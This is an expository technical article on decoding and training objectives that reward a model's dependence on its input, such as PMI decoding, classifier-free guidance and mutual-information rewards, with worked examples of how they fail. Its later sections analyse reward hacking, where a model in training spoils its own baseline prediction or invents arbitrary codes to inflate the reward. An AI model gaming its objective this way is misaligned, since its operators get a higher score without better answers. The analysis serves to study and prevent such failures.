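# Objectives That Reward Dependence on a Conditioning Signal, and How They Fail

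## What does it mean to reward a model for depending on its input?

A generative model turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer, a photograph into a caption, or a description into a picture. Many methods aim to make the output depend more strongly on the input. Most of them compare the model's prediction with the input present to its prediction with the input removed, damaged or replaced, and reward the difference. Some apply this reward while the model generates its output, others during training. A related quantity, empowerment, measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens next.

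The methods exist because models often make too little use of their input. In an early example, *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) trained a neural chatbot on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Its top reply to "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know". Better replies, such as "My name is Robert" and "Twenty-five", ranked lower. The researchers attributed this partly to frequency. "I don't know" appears in 0.45% of the sentences in their subtitle data, a high rate for such varied material, while any one informative reply is rare.

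Captions have a similar problem. Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions* that people who write captions for training data usually call a German shepherd a dog. A model that learns to match those captions produces text that fits many other pictures equally well.

In other cases the model relies on its training instead of its input and gets the answer wrong. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave the language model LLaMA a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina has won, the model still answered "Two", in part because its training data was out of date. Models can also ignore instructions. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, show a chatbot that was instructed to respond enthusiastically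 but explained the Cambridge Analytica scandal in the tone of an encyclopedia.

A reward for dependence on the input treats "I don't know", "a dog" and "Two" alike, even though the first two are acceptable outputs that carry little information and the third is false.

### Pointwise mutual information

Call the input whose influence matters the conditioning signal, c, and the output y. The conditional prediction p(y|c) is the probability the model gives to y when the signal is present. The baseline prediction p(y) is the probability it gives to y without the signal. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the two on a logarithmic scale:

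PMI(y; c) = log p(y|c) − log p(y)

Pointwise mutual information is positive when the signal makes the output more likely, zero when it makes no difference, and negative when it makes the output less likely. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues, 2021) traces the measure to Robert Fano's 1961 work, and its use in computational linguistics to Church and Hanks's 1989 study of word association.

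Suppose a chatbot only ever receives two questions, "How old are you?" and "What is your name?", equally often. To either one it replies "I don't know" 60% of the time. Otherwise it gives the fitting answer, "Twenty-five" or "Robert". The baseline probabilities, averaged over both questions, are then 0.6 for "I don't know" and 0.2 for each of the others. Now someone asks its age. With logarithms to base 2, which give PMI in bits, the replies compare as follows:

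| Reply to "How old are you?" | p(y\|c) | p(y) | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.6 | 0.6 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| "Twenty-five" | 0.4 | 0.2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| "Robert" | 0 | 0.2 | minus infinity |

(A real model would give "Robert" a tiny probability, and so a large negative PMI.) "I don't know" is the most likely reply, but its PMI is zero because the question doesn't change its probability.

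Mutual information is the average of PMI over all signals and outputs, each pair weighted by how often it occurs:

I(C; Y) = Σ p(c, y) · [log p(y|c) − log p(y)]

For this chatbot the average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits. A chatbot that always gave the fitting answer would reach 1 bit, the full information about which of two equally common questions was asked. Mutual information is never negative, although individual PMI values can be.

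Measuring dependence this way is useful even when nobody rewards it. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) applies a version of PMI to each word of a translation, comparing the word's probability with and without the surrounding sentences. The values are high for words such as the French *votre*, where the translator has to know how formally two people address each other.

PMI is also symmetric, so it equals log p(c|y) − log p(c), which measures how much easier the question is to guess once you've seen the reply. Someone who overhears "Twenty-five" can tell which question it answers, but "I don't know" could answer any question. Rewarding PMI therefore rewards outputs that identify their input.

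### One score, several notations

Few methods reward PMI alone. Most add it to the baseline with a weight:

score(y) = log p(y) + γ · [log p(y|c) − log p(y)]

The weight γ is the guidance scale. At γ = 0 the signal has no effect. At γ = 1 the two baseline terms cancel, leaving the conditional model. Above 1, the signal gets more weight than the conditional model gives it. Sanchez and colleagues write the score in this form and apply it to each token (a word or piece of a word). Without the logarithm, the score is p(y) · [p(y|c)/p(y)]^γ.

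In the chatbot example, "I don't know" has a probability of 60% at γ = 1, and "Twenty-five" has 40%. At γ = 2, the two replies get weights of 0.6 × 1² = 0.6 and 0.2 × 2² = 0.8, so "Twenty-five" becomes more likely, at about 57% to 43%. At γ = 4, its probability is 84%. The two replies are equally likely at about γ = 1.58. Raising γ changes only how the model's two predictions are combined, not what the model has learned.

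Much of the literature measures the extra push from the ordinary model, so that zero means no change. Shi and colleagues use a contrast strength α:

(1 + α) · log p(y|c) − α · log p(y)

Collecting terms gives log p(y) + (1 + α) · PMI, so α = γ − 1. Their settings of α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for questions where document and memory conflict correspond to γ = 1.5 and γ = 2. Image generation has the same convention with different letters. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) uses w for the strength, and *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses s, both equal to γ − 1. It is easy to confuse s with γ because Chen and colleagues also call s the "guidance scale", but s = 1 means γ = 2.

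The dialogue score in Li and colleagues looks less similar:

log p(y|c) − λ · log p(y)

Here λ sets the penalty on replies that are common whatever the message. The common score expands to γ · log p(y|c) − (γ − 1) · log p(y). Dividing it by γ, which is positive, does not change which output ranks first, and gives the dialogue score with λ = (γ − 1)/γ. So λ = 0 is the ordinary model (γ = 1), λ = 0.5 is γ = 2, and λ = 0.9 is γ = 10. Pure PMI, λ = 1, is the limit as γ grows without bound. λ is easy to misread because most of the range of γ corresponds to values of λ just below 1.

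The two forms are equivalent for ranking, but random sampling from the scores gives different results because dividing by γ flattens the distribution. For text, the score for a whole sentence is also not a probability distribution, and Kornblith and colleagues remark that it is not obvious how to sample from it one token at a time. The usual practice is to rescale at every token, which makes no difference if the program always takes the top token.

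Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step a network predicts the noise, and Ho and Salimans combine two such predictions as (1 + w) times the one with the label minus w times the one without. Predicted noise is proportional to the slope of the log probability, so if the predictions were exact, the combination would follow the slope of the common score. Ho and Salimans note that with a real network, the result need not be the slope of any quantity.

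### What counts as the baseline

The formula doesn't specify how to make a prediction "without the signal." A language model can run without its prompt. An image generator usually has to learn the baseline, which Ho and Salimans teach by randomly replacing the label with a blank during training. Shi and colleagues keep the question in both predictions and remove only the document from the baseline, so the reward covers only the document's influence. If the document makes no difference to the prediction, their subtraction has no effect at any value of α.

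Other methods damage the signal instead of removing it. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add noise to the image. When they add more noise to a photograph of a black banana, the model leans towards "yellow" and "green". Subtracting the noisy prediction is meant to remove this bias. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) cover patches of the image, 60% of them in one example, arguing that noise tends to leave the contents recognisable. They use the comparison between predictions from the original and covered images as a bonus during training.

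Another option is to replace the signal. Chen and colleagues train an image generator on matched and mismatched pairs of images and labels. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) train a language model to follow written principles. Their baseline is the average probability of a response across several sets of principles.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) is the loosest application of this idea. It subtracts the log probabilities of a small language model from those of a large one and uses the difference to choose text. The difference is generally not PMI, because both models may be given the same prompt. It becomes PMI if the same model is used for both terms and the second copy isn't given the prompt. To stay near the ordinary model, the method uses a plausibility constraint instead of γ, discarding any token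 whose probability under the large model is below a set fraction of the top token's.

Empowerment uses mutual information itself. The signal is the agent's action, or a series of actions, and the output is the later state of its surroundings:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions A, and S′ is the later state. Klyubin and colleagues proposed the idea in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate it with a corkscrew, which people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it keeps their options open. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the measure to a human programmer instead of the agent, and train a coding assistant to increase the influence of the programmer's actions.

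| Family | Conditioning signal | Baseline prediction | Where the score acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI decoding in dialogue | The message | The reply's probability without the message | Generation | Li and colleagues |
| Guidance in language models | The prompt | Same model, prompt dropped | Generation | Sanchez and colleagues |
| Context-aware decoding | A document | Same model and question, no document | Generation | Shi and colleagues |
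| Caption guidance | The image | Same model, zeros in place of the image | Generation | Kornblith and colleagues |
| Contrastive decoding | The large model's extra ability, sometimes a longer context | A smaller model | Generation | Li and colleagues |
| Visual contrastive decoding | The image | Same model, noisy image | Generation | Leng and colleagues |
| Guidance in image generators | A label or description | Same network, blank label | Generation | Ho and Salimans |
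| Condition contrastive alignment | A label or description | Mismatched labels for the same image | Training | Chen and colleagues |
| Mutual-information fine-tuning | Written principles | Average over several sets of principles | Training | Fränken and colleagues |
| Perception bonus | The image | Same response, image partly masked | Training | Wang and colleagues |
| Empowerment | An agent's or person's actions | The later state, averaged over possible actions | Choice of actions, or training | Salge and colleagues; Ellis and colleagues |

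### Proxies and the ways they fail

Rewarding dependence on the input is a means to another end. A person who asks for a caption wants it to be accurate and readable, and perhaps specific enough to pick out the picture. Accuracy and readability are hard to compute, but PMI can be computed from the model's own probabilities, so a designer optimises PMI and hopes that the captions will improve too. PMI is then a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without improving the real aim, or while making it worse.

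A familiar case of reward hacking is the boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites this case and gives the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. In the paper's example, an owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen but rewards a cleaning robot only for the attic. The robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. The definition is very strict. If all randomised ways of behaving are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only when it or the true reward is constant, so nearly every proxy counts as hackable, including good ones.

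*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more discriminating test. It starts from a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward across what the base policy does, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. The test applies well to the common score, where the obvious base policy is the ordinary model at γ = 1. PMI is a fair proxy if, among the outputs that model already produces, those with higher PMI tend to be better. This doesn't establish that PMI remains a fair proxy at γ = 5.

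One recognisable failure is exaggeration, where the output shows the features tied to the signal more strongly than real examples do. For example, someone might ask for a picture of a strawberry and get one that is redder and glossier than real strawberries.

Degenerate specificity is output that identifies the signal well but is rare, garbled, false or useless. For example, the caption "wagon wagon meter chrome wagon" might single out one photograph of a parked car among thousands, but it is too garbled to be useful to a reader.

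The risk that a model will exploit the measure arises mainly in training, when the model also supplies the probabilities that set its reward. For example, a model might receive a bonus for the gap between its prediction with an image and its prediction with the image masked. It can widen that gap by reading the image better, but also by getting worse at predicting without the image, which doesn't improve its answers.

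## What does the mathematics predict when this reward is maximised?

Degenerate specificity, exaggeration and exploitation all follow from the formulas above, and small worked examples show how strong the reward has to be before each appears. The probabilities in these examples are invented, so the thresholds in real models are different, but they arise for the same reasons.

### Specific captions and garbled ones

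Because PMI is symmetric, it equals log p(c|y) − log p(c). The second term depends only on the signal, so it is the same for every output. The first term is at most zero, because no probability exceeds 1. PMI therefore has a ceiling of −log p(c), and every output that identifies the signal with certainty reaches it, whether it is a good description or a meaningless string.

Suppose a captioning program works on 1,000 equally likely photographs, one of which shows a spaniel. The ceiling is log₂ 1000, or 9.97 bits. Here are three captions the program might give that photograph, with their weights p(y) · [p(y|c)/p(y)]^γ at three guidance scales:

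| Caption | p(y\|c) | p(y) | PMI (bits) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3.58 | 7.2 | 86 | 1,037 |
| "a spaniel" | 0.10 | 0.002 | 5.64 | 5.0 | 250 | 12,500 |
| A garbled string | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 9.97 | 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 |

The garbled string is very unlikely even for this photograph, but the program never produces it for any other, so someone who read it could pick out the right photograph every time. With "a spaniel" they would be right 5% of the time, and with "a dog" 1.2%.

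"A dog" and "a spaniel" have equal weights when 0.05 × 12^γ = 0.002 × 50^γ, which gives γ = log 25 / log(50/12), or about 2.26. "A spaniel" and the garbled string have equal weights at γ = log 20,000 / log 20, or about 3.31. So the reward favours "a spaniel", as its designer hoped, when γ is between 2.26 and 3.31, and favours the garbled string above that.

Kornblith and colleagues also write the weight, up to a constant factor, as p(y) · p(c|y)^γ. When γ is a whole number, p(c|y)^γ is the chance that γ people, each guessing independently from the caption, all pick the right photograph. Raising γ adds more guessers but does not change the factor p(y), the caption's ordinary probability.

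These thresholds apply to a program that takes the highest-scoring caption. A program that samples whole captions at random can fail at a lower γ, because there are many possible garbled captions. If there were 1,000 of them, each with the probabilities in the table, their combined probability would be 10% at γ = 1. At γ = 2 their combined weight would be 100, against 12.2 for the two sensible captions, so about 89% of the captions drawn from this set would be garbled.

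The result changes if the program also considers a better caption, such as "a spaniel carrying a red slipper", with p(y|c) = 0.01 and p(y) = 0.00001. This caption also fits only one photograph, so its PMI is 9.97 bits, the same as the garbled string's. Pure PMI can't separate the two, but the common score includes log p(y), which gives the slipper caption 100 times the weight of the garbled one at every γ. Above about γ = 1.93, the slipper caption also outscores "a dog". A garbled string wins only if no good caption identifies the photograph equally well, or if the program never considers one that does, which can easily happen when it writes one word at a time.

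A plausibility constraint also removes the garbled string. If it discards captions with less than a tenth of the top caption's ordinary probability, the cut-off is 0.06, which keeps "a spaniel" but unfortunately removes the slipper caption.

### Why rare outputs have an advantage

Williams (2022) points out in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* that PMI has a second ceiling, −log p(y). The program uses "a dog" for 5% of its captions, so "a dog" cannot score above log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, however well it fits. A rare caption has a much higher ceiling.

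Williams illustrates the effect with historical smallpox data from Sheffield, where about 5% of vaccinated patients and about 50% of unvaccinated patients died. Only 12% of the patients were unvaccinated, and the PMI between being unvaccinated and dying is 2.30 bits. If half had been unvaccinated, with the same death rates in each group, the PMI would have been 0.87 bits, even though vaccination would have made the same difference to a patient's chances. The mutual information would instead have risen, from 0.108 to 0.205 bits, because it weights each combination by how often it occurs.

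Williams describes two corrections for this, but neither ranks "a spaniel" first in this example. One divides PMI by −log p(c, y), where p(c, y) is the probability of the signal and output occurring together. It gives 0.335 for "a dog", 0.425 for "a spaniel" and 0.429 for the garbled string, so the garbled string still narrowly scores highest. The other multiplies PMI by p(c, y), which ranks "a dog" first again.

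### Errors in very small probabilities

So far the probabilities have been exact. Suppose the program underestimates how often the garbled string appears overall, and puts p(y) at 0.00000001 instead of 0.0000001. The string's PMI rises by log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, to 13.29 bits. This exceeds the ceiling of 9.97 bits that holds for true probabilities, which can happen because the program makes the two predictions in separate runs and nothing forces them to be consistent.

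The common score subtracts (γ − 1) · log p(y), so a higher guidance scale magnifies any error in estimating p(y). A tenfold underestimate adds 3.32 bits to the score at γ = 2 and 13.3 bits at γ = 5. If p(y) were underestimated tenfold for the garbled string in the table above, the string would outscore "a spaniel" from γ = 2.30 instead of 3.31, leaving almost no range in which "a spaniel" scores highest. It would also outscore the slipper caption above γ = 3. A tenfold overestimate would keep the garbled string behind "a spaniel" until about γ = 11.

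Errors of this size are hard to rule out. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n almost always contains no cases, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Seeing the garbled string even a few times would require tens of millions of captions. Language models can calculate a string's probability directly, but *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that they underestimate the probability of rare well-formed sequences and overestimate that of rare ill-formed ones.

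Part of this may cancel, because the guidance scale magnifies only the difference between the two predictions' errors. If both predictions overestimate a string by the same factor, its PMI doesn't change, and its score rises by the logarithm of that factor whatever the value of γ. Only measurement can show how closely a real model's errors match with and without its signal.

### Exaggeration

Images need a different example, because features such as colour vary continuously. Let y be the redness of a picture, on a scale where the average picture is 0 and the average picture of a strawberry is 1. Suppose redness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a variance of 1 for pictures of strawberries and 4 for pictures in general.

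The common score corresponds to a distribution proportional to p(y|c)^γ · p(y)^(1−γ). Leaving out constants, its logarithm is

−γ(y − 1)²/2 + (γ − 1)y²/8

The y² terms add up to −(3γ + 1)y²/8, and the y term is γy. This is the logarithm of another normal distribution, with

mean = 4γ/(3γ + 1) and variance = 4/(3γ + 1)

At γ = 1, these equal the mean and variance of the real strawberries. At γ = 2, the mean is 1.14 and the variance is 0.57, so the pictures are slightly too red and much too similar. As γ grows, the variance tends to 0 and the mean tends to 4/3, the redness at which PMI peaks, so all the pictures converge to that redness.

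Most of the damage in this case is lost variety. About 23% of real strawberry pictures have a redness below 0.25. At γ = 5, only about 2% do, although the mean redness moves by only a quarter of a unit.

A different baseline gives a very different result. Luhman and Luhman (2022), in *Optimizing Hierarchical Image VAEs for Sample Quality*, derive the general formula. In the notation used here, one divided by the new variance equals γ divided by the conditional variance, minus (γ − 1) divided by the baseline variance. The next table keeps the strawberry distribution and changes only the variance of the baseline:

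| Baseline variance | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 | As γ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | mean 1.09, variance 0.73 | mean 1.14, variance 0.57 | mean 1.25, variance 0.25 | mean tends to 4/3, variance to 0 |
| 1 | mean 1.5, variance 1 | mean 2, variance 1 | mean 5, variance 1 | mean grows without limit |
| 0.5 | mean 3, variance 2 | no valid distribution | no valid distribution | no valid distribution |

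With equal variances, PMI equals y − 1/2 in natural logarithms, so a redder picture always scores higher. The mean equals γ, and the overshoot has no limit.

When the baseline is narrower than the conditional distribution, PMI curves upwards. Very red pictures are rare among strawberries but much rarer in the baseline, and dividing by that tiny probability gives them enormous weights. In this example, the weights no longer add up to a finite total once γ reaches 2, so no distribution exists. In general, γ must stay below the conditional variance divided by the difference between the two variances.

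The baseline covers all pictures, but it can still be narrower than the distribution for a single signal. Its variance can't be smaller than the average variance across signals, but some signals allow more variety than the baseline does. A request for an abstract painting, for example, might allow almost any amount of red. The baseline can also be too narrow because it was learned badly.

Luhman and Luhman met this problem in an image generator that builds pictures from many layers of random numbers. They avoided it by extrapolating the mean and variance separately, which always gives a valid distribution. At high settings they still saw saturated colours and, rarely, numbers too large for the computer to handle. But guidance also helped. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images fell from 37.0 without guidance to 17.9 at their strongest setting. (Lower is better.)

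This doesn't contradict the Gaussian calculation, which measures the distortion of the model's own distribution. Luhman and Luhman argue that imperfect models give too much probability to pictures unlike any in the data. If a model's pictures of strawberries vary more than real ones, reducing the variance can bring their distribution closer to the real one, even though its mean moves further from the real mean.

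### When the overshoot disappears

Exaggeration also depends on how much the labels overlap. If no picture could fit more than one label, then p(y) = p(c) · p(y|c) for any picture y that fits label c, and its PMI is −log p(c). The reward is then the same for every picture that fits the label, so raising γ changes nothing. Strawberries become redder only because pictures with other labels can be red too, and redness is partial evidence about the label.

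In *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion about diffusion models. They simulated guidance towards one of two normal clusters. In two dimensions, the guided samples overshot the cluster's mean and had too little variance. In 200 dimensions, with the clusters much further apart, both effects almost disappeared, even at γ = 16. They attribute this to guidance acting only in the early, noisy steps. Once a sample has settled into a cluster, the difference between the predictions with and without the label is zero.

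That argument assumes a baseline accurate enough to represent every cluster. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, think this is unrealistic, because models produce much worse images without a label than with one. They treat the baseline as a single broad normal distribution and the conditional prediction as several clusters around its centre. Guidance then multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by γ and concentrates samples around one point. With only one cluster, their result reduces to the equal-variance row of the table. They found both effects in large image generators, though the concentration was limited.

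So a crude baseline can cause exaggeration that a perfect one would not. Diffusion samplers also don't draw exactly from the distribution calculated here, as *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) shows.

### Raising the reward by spoiling the baseline

In training, the model's probabilities are no longer fixed. Let π(y|c) be the model's prediction with the signal, and q(y) the baseline prediction in the reward. The model's true marginal, m(y), is how often it produces y, averaged over all signals. The baseline q does not necessarily equal m.

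The reward is log π(y|c) − log q(y). Adding and subtracting log m(y) splits it in two:

[log π(y|c) − log m(y)] + [log m(y) − log q(y)]

Now average over the signals and the model's outputs. The first bracket becomes the mutual information between signal and output. The second becomes Σ m(y) · log[m(y)/q(y)], known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of m from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. So

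average reward = mutual information + divergence of m from q

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gives this identity and traces its use to work from 2003. Researchers usually minimise the total to limit how much information a model keeps about its input. That is safe because it also pushes q towards m, whereas maximising the total rewards the model for making its baseline wrong.

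Suppose there are two equally likely signals, each with one right answer, and the model always answers correctly. The true marginal gives each answer a probability of 1/2. If the baseline matches this marginal, the reward is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, all of it mutual information. Now suppose the model learns to give each answer a probability of only 1/1024 when the signal is missing, and to assign the rest to other text. The reward rises to log₂ 1024 = 10 bits, even though the model's answers to real signals haven't changed.

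A model that ignores the signal can do almost as well:

| Behaviour when the signal is present | Accurate baseline (1/2 each) | Spoiled baseline (1/1024 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right answer | 1 bit | 10 bits |
| Picks an answer at random | 0 bits | 9 bits |

Answering correctly adds one bit of reward in either column, so there is still an incentive to use the signal. But spoiling the baseline adds nine bits. If spoiling the baseline is also easier to learn, most of the increase in reward during training will be unrelated to the signal.

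The identity also provides a check on the baseline. Mutual information can't exceed the information in the signal, which is 1 bit for two equally likely signals and 9.97 bits for 1,000. If the average reward is above that limit, the baseline must be wrong.

### Three ways to protect the baseline

One obvious fix is to freeze q by using a copy of the model from before training. The model then can't change the baseline, but it still controls m, which also affects the divergence. It can shift its outputs towards text that is very unlikely under the frozen copy. If it answers each signal with a string that has a probability of one in ten million under that copy, the reward is about 23 bits.

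A stronger repair is to freeze both terms. In *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, Nam, Li and Jaques (2026) reward PMI calculated by a fixed reference model. They suspected that using probabilities from the model being trained would lead to reward hacking, and compared the two approaches on personalised answers. For one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the win rate on one dataset was 63.5% with only the user's details added to the prompt. It fell to 39.7% after training on the model's own PMI and rose to 78.8% after training on the reference model's. The comparison supports their suspicion but doesn't isolate the cause, because the two approaches also used different training algorithms.

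With both terms frozen, the model can't alter the measure, but it can still seek out whatever the measure overrates. Nam and colleagues limit this with a penalty on moving away from the reference model. If the penalty has weight β, the best possible policy is proportional to

p(y|c) · [p(y|c)/p(y)]^(1/β)

where both probabilities come from the reference model. This is the common score with γ = 1 + 1/β. A penalty weight of 1, as in the objective they write down, corresponds to γ = 2, and a weight of 0.1 to γ = 11. The caption and strawberry examples therefore apply to this kind of training too. In the caption example, the garbled string would take over from "a spaniel" once β fell below about 0.43. Removing the penalty altogether is riskier still: in *UpSkill* (2026), training on a mutual-information reward with neither a penalty nor a reward for correct answers often collapsed.

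The third approach calculates the baseline from the model's own predictions under several signals, as Fränken and colleagues do with their sets of principles. With K signals, including the one that produced the output, the reward is

log { π(y|c) / [average of π(y|c′) over the K signals] }

The numerator is one of the K terms in the average, so the ratio can't exceed K and the reward can't exceed log K. In the two-answer example the maximum is 1 bit, and the model can't raise it by behaving strangely when the signal is missing. This limit depends on including the matching signal in the average. Poole and colleagues also describe a version that leaves it out, in which the two-answer example would have a baseline of zero and an infinite reward.

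With 128 signals the reward is capped at 7 bits, so a caption that picks out one photograph in 1,000 doesn't get full credit for its specificity. This may not matter much, because garbled strings gain most when extreme specificity is rewarded.

### Useful answers and codes

Even with a perfect baseline, wrong or unhelpful answers can maximise the reward. The chatbot with two questions reaches 1 bit of mutual information if it always gives the fitting answer. It also reaches 1 bit if it swaps the answers, replying "Robert" when asked its age, or if it replies "I don't know (1)" to one question and "I don't know (2)" to the other.

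If every output is given a new label and no two outputs share one, each relabelled output keeps the p(y|c) and p(y) of the original. Each PMI value therefore stays the same, and so does the average. *Beyond Normal* (2023) includes a proof for continuous quantities, covering any continuous relabelling that keeps different values distinct.

In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) cut images of handwritten digits in half and trained networks to turn each half into a list of numbers. They used only networks whose output can be converted back into the original, so no information is lost and the mutual information between the two outputs is always at its maximum. They then trained such a network to make the digits hard to recognise. A simple classifier was right about 85% of the time on the raw pixels, and it did worse on this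 network's output. They also give the example of a PNG file, which contains everything in the original image but whose raw bits would be a poor input for a simple classifier.

Maximising mutual information often works anyway, which Tschannen and colleagues attribute to the design of the networks and the biases of the estimates. In the same experiments, ordinary training on an estimate of mutual information made the networks' outputs more useful, even though the true mutual information never changed. More flexible estimators, which can measure mutual information more accurately, sometimes led to worse results.

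For language models, a fixed reference model supplies a similar bias. It has learned from ordinary text that "Robert" is an unlikely reply to a question about age, so that reply has a strongly negative PMI. The model being trained has the most freedom to invent a code when it also supplies the probabilities.

### Dependence on the wrong part of the signal

A signal usually contains more than anyone needs. Let T be the part that matters, such as the breed of dog in a photograph. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total:

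I(C; Y) = I(T; Y) + I(C; Y | T)

The first term measures how much information the output gives about the breed, and the second measures how much it gives about the rest of the photograph once the breed is known.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely photographs, with 256 of each of four breeds. A program could caption them in several ways:

| What the caption gives | About the breed | About everything else | Total |
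|---|---|---|---|
| The breed | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Which way the dog faces, and whether the flash fired | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| A serial number within the breed | 0 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| A file number unique to the photograph | 2 bits | 8 bits | 10 bits |

The second row assumes that both details are evenly split and unrelated to breed. The first two captions earn the same reward, although only one answers the question. A serial number that reveals nothing about the breed earns four times as much as naming the breed. The file number does identify the breed, but only to someone who has the list matching file numbers to breeds.

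In *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this split for the opposite purpose, to stop image classifiers from memorising irrelevant details. They prove that two networks can retain the same total information about their inputs but divide it differently between the category and everything else, so penalising only the total can't control the division. They add a second penalty on the details within each category, which helped most clearly in classification with little training data.

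A designer who wants to increase dependence could do the reverse and reward only I(T; Y), which requires someone to define T. Zhang and colleagues can take it from the labels in their data, but a person asking for a caption rarely specifies which facts matter. Even I(T; Y) is unchanged by relabelling, so four arbitrary code words would score as well as the four breed names.

### What is left to experiment

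The useful range of γ may be wide, narrow or empty, depending on how much probability a real captioning model gives to garbled strings and whether its search ever finds them. The formulas don't predict either of these. They also don't show whether a model's distribution is too broad to begin with, in which case some exaggeration may be worth accepting. For training, it is an open question whether a model learns to use the signal before it learns to degrade the baseline.

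## Does pointwise mutual information decoding produce specific text or odd text?

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) decoding has produced both specific and odd text. Odd text is more common when a program uses PMI to build a sentence word by word than when it uses PMI to choose among finished sentences.

Both approaches appear in the dialogue study by Li and colleagues. Four stock phrases, including "Oh my god" and "I don't know what you are talking about", made up 32% of the replies from their subtitle-trained chatbot. They left its training unchanged and changed only how it picked a reply.

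### Subtracting and reranking

The first procedure subtracts a language model's score while the reply is being written:

1. The chatbot gives each possible next word a log probability, based on the message and the reply so far.
2. The program subtracts λ times the log probability from a language model that sees only the reply so far.
3. It keeps the 200 best partial replies and repeats the process, up to 20 words.

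The second procedure reranks finished replies:

1. The ordinary chatbot writes a long list of likely replies.
2. Another network, trained with messages and replies swapped, estimates how probable the message is given each reply, p(c|y).
3. The program picks the reply with the highest (1 − λ) · log p(y|c) + λ · log p(c|y).

Both procedures also adjust for length. Because PMI is symmetric, the two scores would rank any set of replies the same way if the probabilities were exact. In practice, reranking can only choose replies to which the ordinary chatbot already assigned high probability.

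Li and colleagues trained and tested one set of models on Twitter conversations. They trained another on film subtitles and tested it on film scripts. BLEU measures overlap with replies that people wrote, and variety is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of words.

| Method | Twitter BLEU | Twitter variety | Film BLEU | Film variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.0136 |
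| Subtraction | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| Reranking | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.0303 |

Reranking did better on Twitter but worse on film subtitles. Li and colleagues attribute the worse result to the subtitle chatbot's candidate lists, which contained mostly dull replies and so left few others to choose from.

Human judges compared reranked replies with ordinary ones for 1,000 Twitter messages, and preferred the reranked replies by a small margin. However, they were following instructions to prefer specific replies, which the score also rewards. In a separate test of overall quality, the reranked replies averaged 3.84 out of 5, but the judges didn't rate the ordinary chatbot. Variety alone wasn't enough to win the judges' preference, since an older translation-based system had more varied replies (0.351 on the same measure) but lost to reranking by a wider margin than the ordinary chatbot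 did.

### Why subtraction damaged grammar

A language model gives high probabilities to fluent sentences as well as dull ones, so subtracting its score penalises both. Li and colleagues expected any λ below 1 to prevent ungrammatical replies, because the chatbot's own prediction should penalise bad grammar more heavily than the subtraction rewards it. In practice, some ungrammatical replies escaped that penalty. The earlier caption example shows that this can happen even with exact probabilities. The garbled string overtook "a spaniel" at γ = 3.31, which corresponds to a λ of only about 0.70.

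The errors tended to come late in the reply, especially in long ones. In the networks of that time, the message had less and less influence as the reply grew, so the two log probabilities became nearly equal. Subtraction then leaves only a fraction (1 − λ) of the chatbot's preference for fluent words, measured in log probability. A 100-to-1 preference becomes 10-to-1 at λ = 0.5 and about 1.6-to-1 at λ = 0.9. With a preference that weak, a small error in either model can change which word is chosen.

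Li and colleagues fixed this by applying the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the reply. Fading the penalty out worked no better. The results in the table use this fix.

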